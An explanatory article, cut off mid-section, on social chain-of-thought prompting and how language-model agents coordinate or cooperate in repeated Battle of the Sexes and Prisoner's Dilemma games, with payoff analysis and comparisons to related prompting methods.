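# Social chain-of-thought prompting and the coordination of language-model agents in mixed-motive games

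## Mixed-motive games and how language models play them

Social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting instructs a large language model to predict another player's move before choosing its own. It is suited to mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Software now encounters such situations outside the laboratory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adapts. A language-model agent consists of the model and a "harness", the code that writes its prompts, calls its tools and returns the results. Some of these agents assist people, and others deal with one another. Suppose two agents have to choose a meeting place for two business partners, each of whom would rather not travel. Both partners would prefer any agreed place to no meeting, but each agent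 has a reason to hold out for its own partner's side of town, and if both hold out, the partners don't meet.

Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, reduces a situation to its players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on language-model agents in these terms, treating each agent as a player and its objective as its payoff function.

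### Two games

Most of what follows concerns two small games. Their payoffs come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (preprint 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* 2025), the study that introduced SCoT. The first game is called Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. In each cell, the first number is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

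| | Player 2: Football | Player 2: Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what it believes the others will do. If Player 1 expects Football, its best response is Football, for 10 points instead of 0. If it expects Ballet, its best response is Ballet, for 7 instead of 0. The same goes for Player 2 with the numbers swapped. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Hao and colleagues write the condition as

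U_i(σ_i*, σ_−i*) ≥ U_i(σ_i, σ_−i*) for every player i and every alternative σ_i,

where U_i is player i's expected payoff and σ_−i* stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone except i. Both matches satisfy it. That is the difficulty: there are two of them, each player prefers a different one, and nothing in the matrix settles which to pick.

In a third equilibrium, the players randomize. Player 1 chooses Football with probability 10/17 and Player 2 chooses it with probability 7/17, which leaves each indifferent between the two options. They fail to match about 52% of the time and earn about 4.1 points each on average, less than the 7 that either would get by giving in. People who play such a game once do not clearly do better. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated games*, a paper on the repeated version, cites one-shot experiments in which as many as 60% of attempts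 ended in a mismatch, though the payoffs were different, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The second game is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In this game, defecting is the best response to either move. A player who defects gets 10 points instead of 8 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer the 8 points they would each get from mutual cooperation. Games in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

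Much of the confusion about language models in games starts with calling success in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes "cooperation". Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, while cooperation means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit the others. *Dynamic coordination in efficient and fair strategies* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2021) makes the same distinction, noting that the good outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium of the single round, whereas the Battle of the Sexes has two good equilibria and the players need to settle on one. In the Battle of the Sexes, a purely selfish Player 1 who insists on Football when its partner is set on Ballet loses 7 points it could have had by switching, so the choice reflects a failure to adjust rather than greed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each selfish player does the best it can for itself by defecting,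 and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

All of this assumes that players care only about their own points. Hao and colleagues describe mixed motives by putting a weight α on an agent's private payoff and 1 − α on a payoff that the group shares. If the shared payoff is the sum of both players' points, then cooperating against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 8α + 16(1 − α) and defecting is worth 10, so cooperation is a best response when α is 0.75 or below. Against a defector, defection is still better for any α above zero. When both players have an α in this range, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. An observer who sees only the points cannot tell which of these games a player thinks it is playing.

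### Known endings and taking turns

A single round is called the stage game. Akata and colleagues had the same two players play it ten times and told them the number of rounds at the start.

That announcement matters a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation in a repeated game depends on continuation value, which is what a player expects to earn in later rounds as a result of what it does now. No rounds follow round ten, so neither player can reward cooperation or punish defection, and defection is the best choice, as it would be in a single game. Both players can foresee this, so the choice in round nine cannot affect round ten, and defection is best there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Two players who follow it earn 50 points each, while steady cooperation would have earned them 80 each.

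The argument fails when the ending is uncertain. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. The expected payoff is 8/(1 − p) from cooperating throughout and 10 + 5p/(1 − p) from defecting now. Cooperating is at least as good whenever p is 0.4 or more, so fairly modest odds of another round are enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, though not the only one. The argument does hold for a ten-round game with a known end, so a model that defects there has made no mistake by the standards of game theory, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge.

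The last round causes no such problem in the Battle of the Sexes, where players can divide the gains by alternating between Football and Ballet. Over ten rounds, this gives each player 85 points. If the tenth round is a Ballet round and Player 1 chooses Football, it gets 0 instead of 7. Brocas and Carrillo observe the same in their own version of the game.

Turn-taking is an equilibrium of the repeated game, as Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) note in *Learning to Alternate*. Every round of the pattern is an equilibrium of the stage game, so a player who deviates while the partner carries on loses points and gains nothing later. Akata and colleagues slightly understate this when they call turn-taking "not a straightforward equilibrium". The obstacle is that the repeated game has a great many equilibria, and we cannot predict from theory which one two strangers will find.

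Turn-taking is also hard to start. If each player opens with its own preferred option and both then alternate, they mismatch in every round unless one of them breaks the pattern. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) analyses a strategy in which the players randomize independently and eventually take turns. It divides the benefit of turn-taking into the part due to reduced conflict of interest and the part due to better coordination.

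People coordinate surprisingly well in mixed-motive games, often by taking turns. Brocas and Carrillo had 220 pupils aged 7 to 16 and 70 undergraduates play the Battle of the Sexes for 24 rounds with a fixed partner, then again with a new one. A match paid 5 points to one player and 3 to the other, and a mismatch paid 1 to each. To make the game clear to seven-year-olds, the experimenters presented it as placing two balls on the same pair of scales. They compared each participant's choices from round 5 onwards with a short list of strategies, allowing up to three departures. Among the undergraduates, 71% fitted steady turn-taking in the first game and 77% in the second. They earned an average of 3.67 points a round in the first game, where perfect alternation yields 4. Only 1.9% of the youngest group (grades 2 and 3) fitted steady turn-taking in the first game, while 68.8% of pupils in grades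 8 to 10 did in the second.

Pairs in the experiment tended to start taking turns steadily within a few rounds or never. In 34% of the undergraduate pairs, both players opened with the option that the *other* preferred, so they failed to match in that round, but the choice may signal a willingness to share. The study is a useful but inexact benchmark for language models because its participants played more rounds than the models in the SCoT experiments, did not know when the game would end, and lost less when they failed to match. Arifovic and Ledyard also note that the share of human pairs who alternate varies considerably with the payoffs and with what the players know; other pairs settle on one of the two matches.

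Standard learning rules do not produce alternation. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the average of the other's past moves, which does not preserve their order. According to Arifovic and Ledyard, this rule and the standard reinforcement models settle on one fixed match and never alternate. They mention another algorithm, designed to recognise patterns, that reached alternation in only 0.5% of 300 simulations. Their own learning model matched the behaviour of people who did not know their partner's payoffs. Its simulated players alternated less often than people who did know them, and the gap narrowed only after Arifovic and Ledyard let some of those players start with the idea that alternating might be a good plan. A language model might well have that idea available, since its training text contains plenty about taking turns, but experiments are needed to find out whether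 it acts on it.

### From payoff matrix to prompt

A language model takes text as input, so the experimenter has to describe the game in words. Akata and colleagues turn each cell of the matrix into a sentence stating what both players win for that pair of choices. They rename Football and Ballet as Option J and Option F. Neutral letters matter because the model has very likely seen the famous games in training, and a word like "defect" could prompt a textbook answer instead of a response to the payoffs. Each player receives the rules written from its own perspective, using "you" and "the other player", followed by the current round number and a question about which option it chooses.

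The model replies with a single token, the unit of text (a word or part of one) that it generates at each step. The experimenters set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model gives the more probable of the two letters. After each round, their program adds both players' choices and points to both prompts, then sends the longer prompts back for the next round, up to round ten. The model does not change between rounds, so its only information about its partner is the history in the prompt.

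Several smaller open models, including Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, picked whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95% of the time, so the team left them out of the main experiments. In this format, such a model would look stubborn or generous depending on which option came first. The basic prompt also lists the points without telling the model to collect as many as possible. Experimenters are therefore assuming that the model is trying to maximize its score, so the team also ran a variant that stated a goal.

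A model that answers with a single token cannot write out any reasoning first. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022, elicits reasoning by asking for intermediate steps before the answer or by showing examples that contain them. Because a model generates each token from all the text before it, the steps it writes influence its final choice. In a game, these steps might cover the payoffs, the history or the number of rounds left. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting does not specify what the steps should cover, while SCoT asks the model to predict its partner's move.

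Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. This makes the comparison in experiments of this kind less clear, because a reasoning model asked only for a move may still deliberate first, including by predicting what its partner will do.

Forecasting a partner's moves raises the question of whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. Researchers disagree. Akata and colleagues cite work reporting that GPT-3.5 does well on standard tests, and other work attributing those results to the wording of the prompts. A correct forecast in a repeated game is weak evidence either way, because a player can predict a partner that has alternated for six rounds by continuing the sequence, without considering what the partner wants. Starting to alternate requires more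 because, according to Brocas and Carrillo, both players must intend to take turns and each must trust that the other will.

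## What social chain-of-thought prompting is

SCoT replaces the base prompt's single question with two. In each round, the experimenters' program sends the model the rules and the history and prompts it to predict which option the other player will choose. The program then puts this prediction into a second prompt, which is for the model's own move.

Social chain-of-thought prompting requires the model to commit to a forecast of its partner's move, then refers to that forecast when asking for the model's own move. The payoffs and the number of rounds stay the same, both players still move at the same time, and the model gets no information about its partner beyond what is in the base prompt.

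### One round, written out

In this example of the Battle of the Sexes, Option J is Football and Option F is Ballet. The model is Player 1, who prefers J, and its partner alternates between the two options, starting with J. The model has chosen J every time, so after five rounds it has matched its partner in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and has 30 points. The forecast question below paraphrases the one Akata and colleagues published. The question about the move paraphrases Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which rebuilt the procedure for new experiments. Round 6 runs as follows.

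1. The program tells the model that it is playing a game repeatedly with another player, for ten rounds in total, and that it can choose J or F. Four sentences give the points for each pair of choices: 10 for the model and 7 for the other player if both choose J, 7 and 10 if both choose F, and nothing for either if they differ.
2. The history follows, with an entry for each round. The entry for round 4 states that the model chose J, the other player chose F and neither won any points. In round 5 both chose J, and they won 10 and 7.
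3. The program states that this is round 6 and asks which option the model predicts the other player will choose. The other player's moves so far are J, F, J, F, J, so a model that continues the sequence answers F.
4. The program inserts that F into the next question. Given that the model thinks the other player will choose F in round 6, it should imagine the outcome of each of its own two options, compare which gives it a better result, and choose. J would earn 0 points and F would earn 7, so a model that follows the instruction answers F.
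5. The program adds both moves to both players' histories. If the partner did choose F, the model wins 7 points and the partner 10, and round 7 begins with the same pair of questions.

The base prompt has a single question about the model's own choice instead of steps 3 and 4. SCoT therefore needs two model calls per move, or twenty over a ten-round game.

The "chain of thought" in this version is very short. Kang's program requires a single letter at both steps, and Akata and colleagues' general set-up also takes one-token answers. A model that complies never writes out the comparison between 0 and 7, so the instruction to imagine the outcomes can only affect how it chooses the final letter. Unless it is a reasoning model, the forecast is the only intermediate result it writes down.

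Kang's history lists only the moves, so the model's forecasts are not carried over to the next round. The model can check whether its partner's behaviour fits a pattern, but not how often its own forecasts were right.

### Variations in the wording

Akata and colleagues describe the method in two ways. In most places, they say the model predicts the other player's move and then chooses its own. But in the sentence just before they name the method, they write of asking models to "imagine the possible actions and their outcomes before making a decision", which need not involve a prediction. In the Battle of the Sexes, a model that imagines every outcome only lists the four cells of the payoff matrix it was given, and it still needs some view of what its partner will do to choose a move. A model could also predict its partner's move well and fail to work out how to respond.

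Kang's second question includes the forecast and also tells the model to imagine and compare outcomes. It adds a goal too, telling the model to look for the better result for itself, whereas Kang's base question only asks which option it chooses. If a model plays differently under the two prompts, the forecast, the comparison or the goal may be responsible. An experimenter could separate their effects by keeping the instruction to compare outcomes and leaving out the forecast. The forecast distinguishes SCoT from other prompts that ask for reasoning, so it makes sense to reserve the name for versions that include one.

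Kang's prompts also differ from the original in listing strategies that the other player might follow, with a short description of each. The list appears in both the base prompt and the forecast prompt, which keeps the comparison between them fair. But if the list includes alternation, both prompts give the model an idea that it had to come up with itself under the original prompts. A similar hint brought Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated players closer to the human rate of alternation. Kang's code can also add a line telling the model to strongly expect a particular strategy, in which case the experimenter has supplied much of the model's belief about the other player.

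Even the tense of the question varies. *Position* (2024), a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, uses the same format with Options J and F but asks which option the model thinks the other player *chose*. The tense doesn't affect the best response, because neither player sees the other's move before choosing, but it might affect a language model's play. Kang notes, in a review of earlier experiments, that small changes in framing or instructions can alter models' play markedly.

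### A forecast is a single guess

Kang writes SCoT as two operations. The model first produces a guess ã of the other player's next move, based on the history. It then chooses an action a_i such that

a_i ∈ arg max_a u_i(a, ã),

where u_i is its payoff in the current round. In words, it chooses a best response to its guess. Kang calls this version "myopic", since it leaves out what the move might do to later rounds.

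The model guesses a single move, even when it is unsure. At a temperature of zero, it gives the more probable move, however small the margin. Responding to that move alone can lead to a worse choice than weighing both possibilities. If the model's evidence gives a probability q that the partner chooses J, Player 1 expects 10q points from J and 7(1 − q) from F, so J is better whenever q is above 7/17, or about 41%. If q is 45%, the model predicts F and responds with F, for an expected 3.85 points, when J would have given 4.5. This mistake occurs only when q is between 41% and 50%, and the expected loss is never more than 1.5 points in this game. The loss could be much larger in a game where one of the mismatches is disastrous.

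At a higher temperature, the model's answer varies from one call to the next. Kang treats each answer as a draw from the model's predictive distribution, so a model that gives J a 45% chance forecasts J 45% of the time. These forecasts are only as good as that distribution. *Effect of Private Deliberation*, a paper on language models in repeated games, reports that GPT-4 had difficulty generating random numbers from various distributions. This is a reason for caution about Kang's approach but doesn't refute it, because asking a model for random numbers differs somewhat from sampling its answers to a forecast question.

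The model also may not act on its forecast. Kang cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found models' decisions were systematically inconsistent with the probabilities they reported. SCoT is meant to reduce this inconsistency by repeating the forecast in the question about the move, but the model can still ignore it.

### Where the idea came from

The immediate aim of SCoT was to make GPT-4 act on its predictions of a partner's moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to forecast an alternating partner's moves, it got them right after a few rounds, but when they asked it for a move, it kept choosing its own favourite. It evidently could continue the pattern but did not use it. Their 2023 preprint already contained the procedure, before they had named it.

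They drew on earlier work that used prompts to improve performance on theory-of-mind tests, citing Moghaddam and Honey's *Boosting theory-of-mind performance in large language models via prompting* (2023) for the finding that chain-of-thought prompting helps. A typical test is a description of a situation followed by a question about what one of the characters believes. In a game, a correct answer about the other player earns nothing by itself, so SCoT needs its second question.

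The other inspiration was research on teaching social reasoning to children. According to Akata and colleagues, computer-aided exercises for autistic children normally include questions about different actions and their outcomes. They cite a randomized trial of theory-of-mind training by Begeer and colleagues (2011) and a paper by Westby and Robinson (2014) on how to promote theory of mind. This inspiration probably explains the looser description of SCoT, which closely resembles their account of the exercises. Akata and colleagues also say the approach has improved people's decisions more generally, but give no reference.

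The analogy is imperfect. Such exercises aim to teach a child a lasting skill, whereas SCoT leaves the model unchanged, so the program has to prompt it for a forecast in every round. And GPT-4's forecasts were correct, so its difficulty was not in misjudging its partner.

### Related prompts

Researchers have tried many other prompts to improve how language models deal with partners. The table compares them by showing what Player 1 would choose in a single round if it followed each prompt exactly. We assume that Player 1 expects its partner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to choose Ballet in the Battle of the Sexes. We also assume that Player 1 counts only its own points, unless the prompt concerns joint points.

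| Instruction | What it changes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the other player's move, then choose what is best for you (SCoT) | Belief about the partner | Defect: 10 instead of 8 | Ballet: 7 instead of 0 |
| Bear in mind that the other player sometimes makes mistakes | Reading of past moves | Defect: 10 instead of 8 | Ballet: 7 instead of 0 |
| Maximize the two players' points taken together | Goal | Cooperate: 16 instead of 10 | Ballet: 17 instead of 0 |
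| Consider what would happen if everyone acted as you are about to | Rule of choice | Cooperate: 8 instead of 5 | Football: 10 instead of 7 |

#### Beliefs about the partner

SCoT does not specify how the model should forecast its partner's move, but K-Level Reasoning, which Yadong Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does. It borrows from a theory in behavioural economics that ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. To make its forecast, the model simulates the partner's reasoning at the level below its own. Zhang and colleagues reported that this beat other prompting methods in competitive games such as guessing a fraction of the group's average, where the aim is to be one step ahead of everyone else.

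Trying to reason one step ahead of the other player does little to help two copies of the same player coordinate in the Battle of the Sexes. Suppose that level-0 players choose their own favourites, so Player 1 chooses Football and Player 2 chooses Ballet. At level 1, each expects the other to insist and gives way, so Player 1 chooses Ballet and Player 2 chooses Football. At level 2, each expects the other to give way and insists again. They mismatch whenever they reason at the same level. They match when their levels differ by an odd number, for example when a level-1 player meets a level-0 player, but neither copy can create that difference by thinking harder.

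Later work has studied stepwise reasoning in competitive settings. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had models reason iteratively in resource-allocation games and auctions. They report that the resulting strategies were stronger and less exploitable, meaning that an opponent had less to gain by targeting their weaknesses. We can infer little about coordination from these results, because a partner in a coordination game is not trying to exploit anyone.

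A model can also form a belief about its partner's whole strategy instead of the partner's next move. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Logan Cross and colleagues presented in 2024, writes several hypotheses about another player's strategy, uses them to predict that player's behaviour and keeps the ones that predict well. It therefore tracks which predictions succeed and fail, which Kang's version of SCoT does not. Cross and colleagues tested it in Melting Pot, a collection of competitive, collaborative and mixed-motive multi-agent games, and reported better results than earlier language-model agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They also found that evaluating and refining the hypotheses mattered in the more complex scenarios. Hypothetical Minds is a much larger system than a pair of prompts, so its success is not direct evidence for SCoT.

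Kang's main method is related but more recent. The model receives a menu of strategies and the history, then names one strategy with probability proportional to how well it fits the history. The prompt suggests scoring each strategy's compatibility from 0 to 100 and turning the scores into weights, but the model must reply with only the chosen label. Ordinary code then simulates future rounds and picks the model's strategy, so the model never chooses a move.

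Identifying a partner's strategy is more informative than predicting its next move. In the theoretical analysis of the Battle of the Sexes, Kang uses a menu of eight fixed patterns, including J in every round, F in every round, both kinds of alternation and several longer cycles. If the partner opens with J, F and J again, only alternation starting with J still fits. The model can therefore predict the rest of the game after three rounds, whereas SCoT prompts it to predict only round 4. However, the menu may not contain the partner's actual strategy. In Hypothetical Minds, the model generates its own hypotheses, which avoids this limit, but success depends on whether it generates the right one.

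Deliberation can help an agent without giving it a better picture of its partner. *Effect of Private Deliberation* describes an agent that thinks about past and future rounds before each move, without its opponent seeing those thoughts. It found better moves and earned more in the long run than an agent that did not deliberate in private, but both agents were poor at identifying what type of opponent they faced. So when a prompt that includes a forecast raises a model's score, we can't assume that the forecast was the reason.

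#### Reading a past move

Akata and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. They took the idea from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), who found that people given similar information were more willing to forgive a defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike SCoT, this message gives the model new information, which changes what a defection implies about the other player.

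Before the first round, a model might assign a 90% probability to its partner being a steady cooperator and a 10% probability to its partner always defecting. The partner then defects. If steady cooperators never defect by accident, the model can conclude that its partner always defects. But if they defect by accident one time in ten, the probability that the partner is a cooperator is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%, and there is a good case for giving it another chance.

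That case depends on future rounds, but the table covers only a single round, so its first two rows are identical. In the human experiments, the game had no fixed end, so continued cooperation could benefit a player. GPT-4 also started cooperating again after the note, although its game had a known end and a purely selfish player would have kept defecting.

#### Goals

A prompt can also change what the model is trying to achieve, most directly by telling it to maximize joint points. This amounts to setting Hao and colleagues' weight α on private payoff to zero. Other prompts describe a character for the model to play. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, prompted GPT-3.5 with altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish characters and studied its play in economic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

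Even a model with a generous goal needs to know what its partner will do. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who care only about their joint points can fail to match as easily as selfish players can, because there are two equally good ways to match, each worth 17 points in total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a selfish player defects even if it can predict its partner's move perfectly, but changing its goal could lead it to cooperate.

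Personas are harder to classify than explicit goals. A model told to be an altruist may give more weight to its partner's points, but it may also predict kinder treatment in return. Experimenters cannot tell which of these changed its play unless they also ask it to predict its partner's moves.

#### Rules of choice

A universalization prompt tells the model to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it is about to. Researchers have used it mainly in simulations of groups that share a resource. The model's choice then doesn't depend on what it predicts others will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it compares 8 points for mutual cooperation with 5 for mutual defection and cooperates, so a partner who defects can easily exploit it.

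Asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way can lead to a mismatch in the Battle of the Sexes. Player 1 would get 10 points if everyone chose Football and 7 if everyone chose Ballet, so it chooses Football. Player 2 reasons in the same way and chooses Ballet. The result depends heavily on how the model describes its action. "Everyone insists on their favourite" leads to a mismatch, and so does "everyone gives way". "Everyone alternates, starting with Football" works very well, but a model has to think of that rule before it can ask what would happen if everyone followed it, and two models that universalize separately might still disagree about whose favourite comes first.

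## What game theory says prediction can and cannot do

A player that follows SCoT maximizes its payoff in the current round, so predicting its partner's move can change its choice only if its best move depends on what the partner does. This is the case in the Battle of the Sexes but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. That difference explains most of what the technique can achieve.

### How sure a player needs to be

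Player 1 should choose Football whenever the probability q that its partner will choose Football is above 7/17, or about 41%. More generally, if a player gets A for matching on its favourite option, B for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch, the threshold is B/(A + B).

A player with no idea what its partner will do might assign a 50% chance to each option. It then expects 5 points from Football and 3.5 from Ballet, so it chooses Football, its favourite. It should choose Ballet only if it is more than 59% sure that its partner will. Player 2 is in the same position with the options swapped, so two unsure players each choose their own favourite and both get nothing.

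The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Brocas and Carrillo's payoffs, a player should give way only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its partner will insist. The undergraduates who opened by giving way must have been either very confident that their partners would insist or thinking beyond the first round.

Because SCoT responds to a single guess, it gives way at a slightly lower probability of the other player insisting than the threshold, but that doesn't help two copies of the same player. If each believes there is a 55% chance that the other will insist, two players who weigh the probabilities will both insist and two who follow SCoT will both give way, so neither pair coordinates.

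In the mixed equilibrium, the players match in only about 48% of rounds and average about 4.1 points each. Player 1 could secure the same average whatever its partner does by choosing Football with probability 7/17, which earns an expected 70/17 points. Game theorists call the amount a player can guarantee in this way its security level. The mixed equilibrium therefore gives neither player more than its security level, while turn-taking gives each an average of 8.5 points a round. Each player could gain about 4.4 points a round over the mixed equilibrium if each can anticipate the other.

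### Partners who alternate, copy or refuse to yield

Prediction works best against a partner who switches between the two options every round, regardless of what the other player does. Akata and colleagues programmed such a partner and had it start with the option that the model preferred. Over ten rounds, a player who always picks its own favourite matches this partner five times and earns 50 points. A player who forecasts every move correctly matches it ten times and earns 85. A player who picks its favourite for three rounds while it works out the pattern still earns 78. Correct forecasts from the first round help the partner even more, raising its total from 35 points to 85.

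The partner's future moves don't depend on what the player does now, so the player can do as well as possible over the whole game by choosing the best response in each round, without planning ahead. This only requires the player to forecast the partner's next move correctly and act on that forecast. Under the base prompt, GPT-4 failed to act on its forecasts.

A wrong forecast can be worse than none. A player who expects the alternating partner to repeat its last move is wrong in every round after the first and earns at most 10 points in total. A player whose forecasts are equally reliable in Football and Ballet rounds must be right more than 59% of the time to earn more by following them than by always choosing its favourite.

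Prediction can fail when the partner is also predicting. Suppose each player expects the other to repeat its last move. If they happen to match on Football, both keep choosing it, and one earns 10 points a round while the other earns 7. If each opens with its own favourite, both switch to the other's favourite in the next round, so they mismatch again and continue to do so every round.

| Round | Player 1 expects | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 expects | Player 2 chooses | Points |
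|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Football | – | Ballet | 0, 0 |
| 2 | Ballet | Ballet | Football | Football | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Football | Football | Ballet | Ballet | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Ballet | Ballet | Football | Football | 0, 0 |

They swap places for ever. Each is trying to accommodate the other, and each is wrong every time.

A more sophisticated forecast does not necessarily get the players out of this. Suppose that both are copies of one model at a temperature of zero, and that the model distinguishes the options only by which player favours each one. Before the first round the two copies are in the same position, so either both insist on their own favourite or both give way, and they mismatch. Their histories are then mirror images, so they mismatch in every later round too.

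The players can't match until something distinguishes them, and randomness would distinguish them. If both randomized in the equilibrium proportions until their first match and then took turns, they would average about 76 points each over ten rounds, not far short of 85. A model at a temperature of zero has no such randomness. The wording of the prompt could also break the tie. In the example prompts that Akata and colleagues published, both players see Option J first, so two copies of a small model that always picks the first option would match in every round without predicting anything.

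Experiments with learning programs give similar results. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) used Q-learning, which estimates each action's long-run payoff from experience. They call programs that adapt this way followers, because each one maximizes its own payoff on the assumption that its behaviour does not affect its opponent. In one of their games, both players prefer the same match, which gives each of them 3 points, while the other match gives each 1. Pairs of followers usually matched, but showed no particular tendency towards the better option, and averaged between 1.4 and 1.9 points. The programs played 30,000 rounds and chose at random in 10% of them, which kept them from getting stuck mirroring each other's choices forever.

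The third partner, as Player 2, chooses Ballet in every round. Player 1 soon predicts this and chooses Ballet too, earning 7 points a round instead of 0. No other strategy does better against a partner who really is fixed, but a partner who knows it faces a predictor can exploit this by refusing to yield.

Littman and Stone call that strategy Bully. For each of its own actions i, a Bully works out the follower's best response j*(i), then commits to the action that pays it most given that response:

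i* = arg max_i M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = arg max_j M₂(i, j).

M₁ and M₂ are the payoffs of the Bully and the follower. A Bully in Player 2's position earns 7 points if it leads the follower to Football and 10 if it leads the follower to Ballet, so it chooses Ballet in every round. Over ten rounds, the Bully earns 100 points and the predictor, as the follower, earns 70.

Littman and Stone tested Bully in the game of Chicken, which resembles the Battle of the Sexes in having two equilibria that favour different players. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. In that outcome, the driver who goes straight scores 3.5 points and the one who swerves scores 1.5. Bully averaged about 3.4 points against the followers. Pairs of followers mostly averaged around 2.5, but results varied widely between runs because chance determined which driver swerved.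 One pair averaged nearly 2.9 by mostly cooperating.

Economists have a similar result about reputation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) describes a patient player who faces a series of short-run opponents. If the patient player always takes the action it would most like to be committed to, the opponents eventually expect that action and best-respond to it. A SCoT player stays for the whole game but plays each round like one of those short-run opponents, so a stubborn partner can train it in the same way. Stubbornness works only if the other player yields, and two Bullies in the Battle of the Sexes earn nothing.

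A predictor could resist by refusing to match, losing 7 points each time it does. Suppose its stubborn partner then agrees to take turns for the rest of a ten-round game. After one round of refusal, the predictor earns 75 or 78 points in total, depending on who gets the first turn, compared with 70 if it had given way throughout. After two rounds of refusal, it earns only 68. Resistance is therefore worthwhile in this game only if it works after one round, and a player that maximizes its payoff in the current round never resists. Cooper, Lee and colleagues study the general problem in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. They look for behaviour that punishes the other player enough to deter it while the punisher loses as little as possible.

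### Why a forecast does not produce cooperation

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is best whatever the partner does. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the advantage of defecting is 5 − 3q points, which ranges from 5 when the partner is certain to defect to 2 when the partner is certain to cooperate. The best move is therefore the same however accurate the forecast, so if a model cooperates more under SCoT in a game of this kind, the cause must be something other than the best response to its forecast.

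The model may give weight to more than its own points. Suppose, using the weights that Hao and colleagues propose, that a player gives equal weight to its own payoff and to the two players' total. Mutual cooperation is then worth 12 to it, defecting against a cooperator 10, mutual defection 7.5, and cooperating against a defector 5. This player should cooperate if it is more than 56% sure that its partner will. A forecast of cooperation could well lead it to cooperate, but a forecast of defection would lead it to defect.

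Another possibility is that the player is thinking about later rounds. If both players retaliate permanently against any defection, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever p, the probability of another round, is at least 0.4. If both players instead defected for three rounds and then went back to cooperating, this threshold would rise only slightly, to about 0.42.

SCoT leaves out continuation value. Defecting against a player who then retaliates permanently gains 2 points now and loses 3 in each later round. If the probability p of another round were 0.99, defecting once would lose an expected 297 points later, but a player who looks only at the current round would still defect to gain the 2 points.

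A known ending removes cooperation from the equilibrium, but it does not make constant defection the best reply to every partner. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that always defecting is no longer a dominant strategy once the game repeats. If the partner in a ten-round game cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects until the end, the best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, for 82 points. A SCoT player predicts cooperation in the first round and defects, then predicts defection in the other nine rounds and defects in those too. All ten predictions are correct, but the player earns only 55 points, 27 fewer than the best response would have earned.

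To do better, the player needs a belief about how its partner will react. It might assign probability r to a partner that cooperates until the player defects and then defects forever, and the remaining probability to a partner that always defects. If p is 0.75, starting with cooperation is worthwhile when r is at least 5/12, or about 42%. If p is 0.5, r must be at least 83%. These thresholds resemble the one in the Battle of the Sexes, but here the belief is about the partner's strategy instead of a single move.

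Littman and Stone's experiments show what a learner needs to benefit from such a partner. Their second leading strategy, Godfather, offers an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, and it holds an uncooperative opponent to its own security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amounts to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In their version, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1. The average was 2.95 points, close to full cooperation, when Godfather faced a learner that remembered its own previous action, but only 1.38 when the learner had no such memory. Both learners valued future payoffs, but only the one with the memory could connect its own defection with the punishment that followed. A language model has the full history in its prompt, so it could make that connection, but SCoT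 doesn't direct it to use the connection when choosing a move.

### What one-step prediction converges to

Kang turns these observations into a theorem about games with no fixed end. He assumes that every player follows SCoT exactly, always guessing the partner's most probable move and breaking ties in a fixed way. He also assumes that every player's probabilities for what will happen next become accurate as the game goes on. Then, with probability one, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round after some point.

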